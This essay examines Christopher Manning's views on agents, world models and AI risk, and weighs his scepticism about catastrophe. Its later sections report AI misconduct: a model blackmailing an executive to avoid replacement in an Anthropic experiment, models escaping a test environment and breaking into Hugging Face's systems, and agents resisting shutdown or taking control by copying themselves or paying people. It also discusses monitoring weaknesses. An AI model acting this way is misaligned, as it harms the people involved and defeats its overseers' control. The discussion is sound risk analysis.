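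### Learning to use a website

Manning's group was also working on agents that learn by acting. In his 2024 slides, he gives the example of telling an agent to cancel a shampoo subscription on Amazon. A language model can't know where to click if it has never used the site, and paying people to demonstrate every task on every website is expensive. People learn an unfamiliar site by exploring it, so Manning, his student Shikhar Murty and their colleagues had a language model do the same.

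Their system, NNetNav, takes actions on a website while a second component describes what those actions have achieved. Complicated tasks usually contain simpler ones. To reply to a bug report, for example, an agent must first open the project's page and then its list of issues. So at fixed intervals, NNetNav checks whether the actions so far amount to a sensible task, and abandons the attempt if they don't. The remaining attempts, paired with their descriptions, become training examples without any human demonstrations.

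The group fine-tuned Llama-8b, a small model, on these examples and tested it on WebArena, which contains working imitations of shopping sites, forums and other websites.

| System | Demonstrations used | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b, no fine-tuning | 0 | 1% |
| Llama-8b, tasks invented before exploring | 145 | 4.2% |
| Synatra, a rival 7-billion-parameter agent | 30,000 | 6.3% |
| Llama-8b with NNetNav | 650 | 7.2% |
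| GPT-4o, various methods | 0 | 14.4% to 23.5% |

NNetNav did slightly better than Synatra with about one forty-sixth as many demonstrations, which supports Manning's view that interaction is an efficient way to learn. OpenAI surpassed both scores in January 2025, reporting 58.1% for its Computer-Using Agent, compared with about 78% for people. NNetNav doesn't meet Manning's definition of intelligence, because it learns only in a separate training run, and its weights don't change when a user sends it to a new website.

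### Six breakthroughs

In the February 2025 keynote, Manning predicted more big breakthroughs and said that AI still needed several. He listed episodic memory, deliberate and novel reasoning, planning, world models, lower power consumption, and learning from less data.

The reasoning breakthrough has come, at least in mathematics. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and Mathlib, the software that checked every step, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Alpöge guided the approach,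 but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The best score when that tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%.

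No one can fairly deny that this reasoning is novel. But AI has a great advantage in mathematics because a program can check a proof. Manning's definition also covers uncertain situations where nobody can check the answer, and the evidence there is less clear.

Models have become much better at planning in software. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves dividing up the work, testing the parts and changing course when something fails. Physical planning is much further behind. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues), a Stanford policy brief from July 2026, reports that most robot demonstrations involve short, narrow tasks in controlled laboratories.

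Language models have mostly relied on tools outside the network for episodic memory, the recall of particular past events. An agent can save notes, search them later and add the relevant ones to its prompt. This is useful, but the model must still interpret what it retrieves. Varun Magesh and colleagues, including Manning, found in 2024 that commercial legal research tools built on retrieval still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions. Saving notes also doesn't turn experience into skill the way practice does for a person.

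Manning compared the human brain's 17 watts with the 700 watts of a single Nvidia H100 chip. But the total energy needed to finish a task matters more than power. A chip that did an hour of human work in one minute would use 42 kilojoules, while the brain uses about 61 in that hour. The brain needs far less energy for training. By Manning's figure of 1.1 million chip-days, training Llama 3.1 405B took about 18.5 million kilowatt-hours for the chips alone, about as much as 6,200 brains use in their first 20 years.

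Learning from less data matters most to Manning's argument and has changed least, since leading models still begin with pretraining on enormous collections of text. In the abstract for a May 2025 talk in Adelaide, Manning argued that because intelligence requires adaptability and learning, building from huge curated data "will not truly get us there". The Riemann proof counts against this claim if "there" means the ability to solve hard new problems. But reasoning models also learn from their own attempts, so the curated data he criticized did not produce the proof on its own.

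### World models that respond to actions

World models, the remaining item on the list, are now Manning's main concern. In the April 2026 interview with Latent Space, he said that a system has a world model only if it can predict what will change when someone takes a given action. This is stricter than predicting the next frame of a video:

Video prediction: P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)

Action-conditioned prediction: P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

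Here x is a video frame, s is the state of the world and a is an action. The state could be a list of the objects in a room, their positions and which doors are locked, rather than an image.

Manning doubts that video alone is an efficient way to learn this. Online videos seldom record the actions behind what they show, and those actions are hard to infer. A video of people passing through a door might not show whether they pushed it, pressed a button or triggered a sensor. Zhang and colleagues likewise call action-labeled data the scarcest input for world models, because nobody can scrape it from the web.

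Manning also thinks pixels are the wrong level of detail for long-term prediction. A system would need vast amounts of data to work out from pixels, for example, that someone is a condescending professor. People don't process most of what reaches their eyes, and keep only a rough, meaningful description of whatever they aren't focusing on. Manning bets that a system using such abstractions could need 100,000 times less data, though he gave no measurement to support that figure.

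Moonlake's design follows from this. When a user asks for a bowling game, its reasoning model works out the objects, physics and rules, and implements them with code and a game engine. When the ball hits the pins, they fall, the score rises and a sound comes from the right place. A second model then makes the scene look realistic. Deng explains in *Why World Models Need Structure, Not Just Scale* how the company tries to keep the two jobs separate. It gives each patch on the surface of a simple 3D object a code that identifies the patch without specifying its color or shading. The second model can then make a car look realistic and keep its color the same each time it comes back into view.

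One objection is that scale has outperformed built-in structure before, including in Manning's own work on translation and visual reasoning. He conceded to Latent Space that enough video might eventually solve the problem, and said that "scale is good too". His co-founder Fan-yun Sun acknowledged that Moonlake's approach is short of data and makes photorealism harder to achieve. A game engine also includes only the physics that somebody has programmed into it.

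Recent progress leaves open whether world models need explicit structure. Zhang and colleagues report that early world models could not keep a scene consistent for long, while some newer ones have learned from observation to do so for longer. Even so, Google's Genie 3 could keep a generated world coherent for only a few minutes when it came out in 2025. Other recent models learn to render, predict and act within a single network. Explicit structure may well be more efficient for now, especially for games, but these systems weaken the case that it is necessary.

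### The disagreement with Yann LeCun

Yann LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found a world-model company, Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs. He and Manning agree on the purpose of a world model, which in LeCun's version is to let an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *Top developers are pivoting from chatbots to physical AI*). They also agree that predicting every pixel is wasteful, but they differ over where a model's abstractions should come from.

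LeCun's approach, called JEPA, has a network learn its own. An encoder E turns an observation x and a later observation y into vectors, and a predictor P tries to get from one to the other, given an action a. Training reduces the error:

‖P(E(x), a) − E(y)‖²

The error is measured between vectors rather than images, so the encoder can drop details that are impossible to predict, such as the exact movement of leaves. Training also needs a safeguard, or the encoder could reach zero error by giving every observation the same vector.

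Manning wants to use the abstractions that people already have. He told Latent Space that LeCun regards language as a low-bandwidth way for people to communicate, far inferior to the stream of information from the eyes. Manning countered that chimpanzees see well, have excellent short-term memory, plan and make simple tools, but humans are far ahead of them because language gave us a system of symbols to reason with. He called language a "cognitive tool", a term from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and gave mathematics and programming languages as other examples.

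The comparison is suggestive but doesn't isolate the effect of language. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees', and language also lets people pass on what they learn, which would help even if nobody thought in words. Animals and babies understand a good deal about solid objects without any language. The evidence from AI is also mixed. Models trained largely on symbols have solved difficult mathematics problems, while robots still struggle with unfamiliar rooms.

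The podcast's host pressed Manning on why machines shouldn't learn their own abstractions. Manning agreed that a world model needs a single consistent representation, but rejected LeCun's claim that a model producing one token at a time can't have one. He argued that the model's weights already form a joint model of what it knows. That is a fair answer to LeCun's criticism, but it doesn't explain why human symbols should be better than learned ones. Manning called JEPA a reasonable research bet, but not yet one that everyone should follow.

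Zhang and colleagues say no benchmark is yet adequate for judging whether a world model is safe to use where lives depend on it. For game design, Manning expects users to judge world models by trying them and keeping the ones that let them build what they imagined.

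## 2019 to 2026: do these limits support his doubts about catastrophic risk?

Manning places AGI far in the future partly because he thinks necessary breakthroughs are still missing. He also doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. He has given separate reasons for this doubt, some of which would apply even to a very capable AI.

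### From 2019 to 2025

In *Riding the AI Wave*, his slides for a symposium of the engineering association IEEE, Manning (2019) asked whether people should fear an imminent "singularity", which he defined as machines having AGI. He wrote no answer on the slide, but power and wealth clearly concerned him more. He told the audience to "be afraid of what people with power will use AI to do", and asked whether five to ten technology giants would end up with almost all the money.

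In January 2023 van den Beukel asked Manning about Elon Musk's claim that AI is a greater threat to humanity than nuclear weapons. Manning said that several prominent people, "all white men by the way", wanted to talk about AI taking over the planet, but "I see no reason why this would happen." He thought this obsession took energy away from society's existing problems. Yet in the same interview he predicted that computers would eventually understand language fully, so he wasn't counting on a permanent limit to what they can do.

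In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *Existential Risk?*, Ng (2023) disagreed and cited Manning in support. Ng paraphrased him as saying that a large, quiet majority of the AI community was building useful software, did not share the views of the "loud AI Safety crowd", and believed that people could mitigate the risks.

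A survey later that year partly supports this. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, and about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. But between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Manning took questions from the public in Stanford Online's *Ask About AI With Chris Manning*. He reportedly called confident forecasts that AI would surpass people at almost every task by 2030 "irrational exuberance", though he didn't rule out such progress in the long run.

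In *NLP, linguistics, and philosophy*, the slides for a Stanford lecture, Manning (2024) asked whether a singularity would threaten human survival, and answered mainly with other people's criticisms. François Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, said that no existing model or technique could pose an extinction risk, however far one extrapolates its capabilities from scaling. Joelle Pineau of Meta said that people who treat extinction as infinitely bad can't rationally discuss any other outcome. The researcher Timnit Gebru argued that the debate distracts from harms such as bias and the exploitation of workers.

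Manning made his most specific forecast in April 2025 at a safety workshop in Singapore, in a talk subtitled "The Narrow Path between Cavalier Building and Paralyzing Fear" (Stanford Linguistics, *Manning in Singapore*, 2025). According to one listener, he said that a singularity would not come this decade or next and might never come, and that if it did, it would unfold over decades. He was more concerned that AI would put people out of work and concentrate wealth among the owners of capital, causing unrest.

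Many researchers shared his doubts about the predicted dates for AGI. Fortune reported in March 2025 that many academics saw talk of imminent superhuman AI as marketing. In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

The heads of leading companies now speak differently. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in June 2026 that people would look back on the present as the "foothills of the singularity", according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). A month later, OpenAI's Sam Altman said we are already in the singularity. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject that claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*.

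Part of this dispute is over what "AGI" means. Manning himself has used the term for machines "beyond human-level" and, later in 2024, for machines "at or beyond" human level. The second meaning sets a lower bar, especially under the task-based definition of AGI.

### Regulation

In two 2023 interviews, Manning seemed to take opposite positions on regulation. On Stanford Engineering's podcast, he said there was "just no doubt" that the United States needed to do more to regulate AI, although most members of Congress barely understood how social media works. In the Australian Financial Review's *This Aussie Professor is an AI Legend. ChatGPT Shocked Even Him*, he warned of a boom in misinformation but cautioned regulators against acting too early and stifling innovation.

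These statements are compatible, because someone can want lawmakers to start learning about AI now and still worry that they will write bad rules before they understand it. But Manning didn't answer the hard question of what should prompt lawmakers to act.

Manning has since written, in a set of slides from late 2024 called *Generative AI*, that "we need regulation" as well as responsible action by companies and individuals. His examples concern how people use AI, such as a world where everyone has a perfect facial tracking system. He did not propose limits on model capabilities.

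One possible reason appears in Manning's February 2025 slides, where he concluded from DeepSeek-R1 that the leading American companies were at most six months ahead, and that American policy alone could not determine how AI develops or who controls it. This is a good argument against expecting much from a pause in one country. The small lead also makes AI harder to control, because competing governments would have to agree on how to do it.

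### Motive, distraction and control

Manning said he saw no reason for an AI to take over. Researchers who worry about takeover offer one that doesn't require a machine to love power. Almost any goal is easier to achieve for an agent that keeps running, has more resources and prevents people from changing its goal. An agent told to maximize a company's profits, for example, has a reason to stop an engineer from switching it off, because it can't earn anything once it is off.

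Experiments have since shown models behaving this way. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other ways to protect itself, so this figure doesn't indicate how models behave in ordinary use. But the experiment shows that a model can act against people without being told to.

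At least one serious incident has also occurred outside such fictional settings. In July 2026, as Riemer and Peter recount, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. The models reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent might do something like this without wanting power, simply because getting past a barrier makes its task easier.

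Manning's complaint about distraction is partly fair, because researchers and regulators have limited time and the problems he wanted them to work on are real. He told Stanford Engineering that AI could write persuasive text about a hundred times more cheaply than people, and that developers could tune a model to influence a particular voter. A 2025 study supports his concern about tuning more than his concern about personalization. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, while tailoring its arguments to the individual added little.

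Whether catastrophic risk deserves some of that time depends on how likely it is and how much the work would help. Pineau is right that an infinite harm would outweigh every other consideration, but a finite one is enough to make the case for working on the risk. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Work that reduced that chance from 1% to 0.99% would save 800,000 lives in expectation. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, so the calculation can't determine how much to spend, but it does show that a risk being unlikely is not enough to justify spending nothing.

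The two kinds of work also overlap. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) shares Manning's view that extreme risks should not dominate the conversation, but recommends institutions that reduce existing risks and prepare for new ones. For example, inspectors with access to a company's models could test them for bias and for the ability to help make a weapon. Part of the opposition seems to be social. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who said the two communities "despise each other". Carlini (2025), in *Are large language models worth it?*, took both kinds of harm seriously in a single keynote to language-model researchers.

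Manning's argument about control would matter most if AI became very powerful. He granted in his 2024 and 2025 slides that agents create new risks, since connecting AI to more systems and letting it act on its own makes accidents and malicious use more likely. He also called current AIs "incredibly gullible", and imagined a hacker getting a discount from a customer-service agent by claiming secret government clearance. But he argued that humanity has long controlled things far more powerful than any one person, such as corporations and nation states. He also argued that control doesn't have to be perfect, since dogs are valuable and mostly safe even though people can't fully control them.

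The dog is a poor comparison because people are much better at planning than dogs. Corporations and states are better examples, but they consist of people, who can refuse orders, leak documents or go on strike. They also act at human speed and can't copy themselves overnight.

The record of controlling corporations and states is mixed as well. Manning named climate change as one of the "real risks to humanity", and it is largely the result of corporations and states that nobody managed to restrain. His oldest warning about AI, to fear what powerful people will do with it, is based on the assumption that society doesn't control those people very well.

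A better version of his argument is that society can survive a dangerous AI if people notice the danger in time and have other defenses. According to the same listener, he said in Singapore that developers may never get models to refuse every harmful request, because attackers can disguise requests in endless ways, and that the important controls are further downstream. For example, a laboratory that sells synthetic DNA can screen its orders whether or not a chatbot has helped the customer. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly argues that detection matters more than prevention and that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence. This is plausible if defenders have comparable AI and can see what is happening.

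### The argument from missing abilities

Manning has never set out a full argument from the limits of AI to the conclusion that catastrophe is remote. It would need roughly these premises:

| Premise | Did Manning state it? |
|---|---|
| AI lacks important abilities, such as flexible learning and reliable world models. | Yes |
| Scaling up current methods will not supply them, so AI needs several breakthroughs. | Yes |
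| The breakthroughs will take decades, if they come at all. | Nearly, in Singapore |
| AI cannot cause a catastrophe without these abilities. | No |
| If the abilities arrive slowly, people will notice and respond in time. | No, but his view of social control suggests it |

Together these premises would show that AI will not cause a catastrophe for decades, not that it never will.

The first premise is largely true, although mathematical reasoning should no longer be listed among the limits. On the second, Manning raised four possible obstacles as questions in his late-2024 slides: too little new high-quality data, slower gains in computing, transformers that stop generalizing, and investors who stop paying. None of these had stopped progress by late 2026.

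The time estimate is harder to defend. In both sets of slides, he listed the missing breakthroughs under the heading "AI in the rest of the 21st Century". One of them was deliberate, novel reasoning, which AI achieved in mathematics within two years of the second talk. The others could take much longer. But Manning had also called ChatGPT a "shocking surprise", and being that surprised gives him good reason to be unsure about the next fifteen years.

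### Does catastrophe require human-like learning?

The weakest premise is the unstated one that AI can't cause a catastrophe without the missing abilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith describes a dangerous system as one that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as hacking, persuasion or engineering. It also makes and carries out plans, and understands well enough what it would achieve by gaining power over people and its surroundings.

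Planning and world models, both on Manning's list, matter a great deal for catastrophic risk, but learning from little data does not. If one model needs ten examples to become the world's best hacker and another needs ten million, the second costs more to train, but once trained it can break into the same systems. The gap between a child's 50 million words and a model's trillions is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the finished model is.

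A catastrophe might not require AI to have much independence either. A group that wanted to release a deadly virus would supply the goal, the laboratory and the physical work, and would need AI only for expertise. A model that forgot everything after each conversation could still provide that. Manning's warning about powerful people using AI covers much the same danger, so he can't easily treat catastrophic risk as a separate, science-fiction subject.

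His premise is much stronger for a takeover by AI itself. People would fight back by changing passwords, cutting power and inventing new defenses, and a model with frozen weights might adapt badly over months of conflict. It would also have to keep power stations and chip factories running. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, because robots still do mostly narrow tasks in controlled laboratories.

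An AI agent can get around some of these limits by keeping notes, retraining a copy of itself or paying people to do physical work. It could also take control without causing extinction, by leaving people alive and dependent on it. The limits Manning describes make a takeover harder today, but not impossible.

### What happens as the limits fall

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has come close to testing this argument on real systems. Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" in February 2026 to "low" in August, while noting that the evidence could still support the earlier rating. METR examined the new estimate in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. It based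 this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

This is good evidence for Manning's view of the present, and for his reason. It also shows why the reason may not last. The risk from a misaligned model can be written as a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(F | C, A)

Here C means that the model is capable of causing a catastrophe, A that it attempts something that would cause one, and F that the safeguards fail. Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 1%, 20% and 50%, which makes the risk 0.1%. If the first rises to 90% and the other two stay the same, the risk rises ninetyfold to 9%. A risk that is low because the model's capability is limited can therefore grow even if the model is no more likely to attempt harm and the safeguards are no weaker.

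People might respond before that happens, but METR's findings give little assurance that they would notice. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

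The danger could also begin before a model is released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk that agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would start operating outside the companies' control.

The best defense of Manning is therefore modest, and it doesn't require him to show that a takeover is impossible. AI's remaining limits have kept the risk from misaligned models low so far, and if the missing abilities arrive slowly, institutions will have time to adapt. People are already using AI to harm each other, and he was right to insist that this deserves attention.

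Researchers who take the risk more seriously can accept all of that and still reply that the time is valuable only if people use it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues propose rules that take effect automatically when models reach specified levels of capability, and relax if progress slows. This would also settle when regulators should act, a question Manning left open in 2023. The strictest rules would already be in place if he is wrong about the next two decades, and would rarely apply otherwise.
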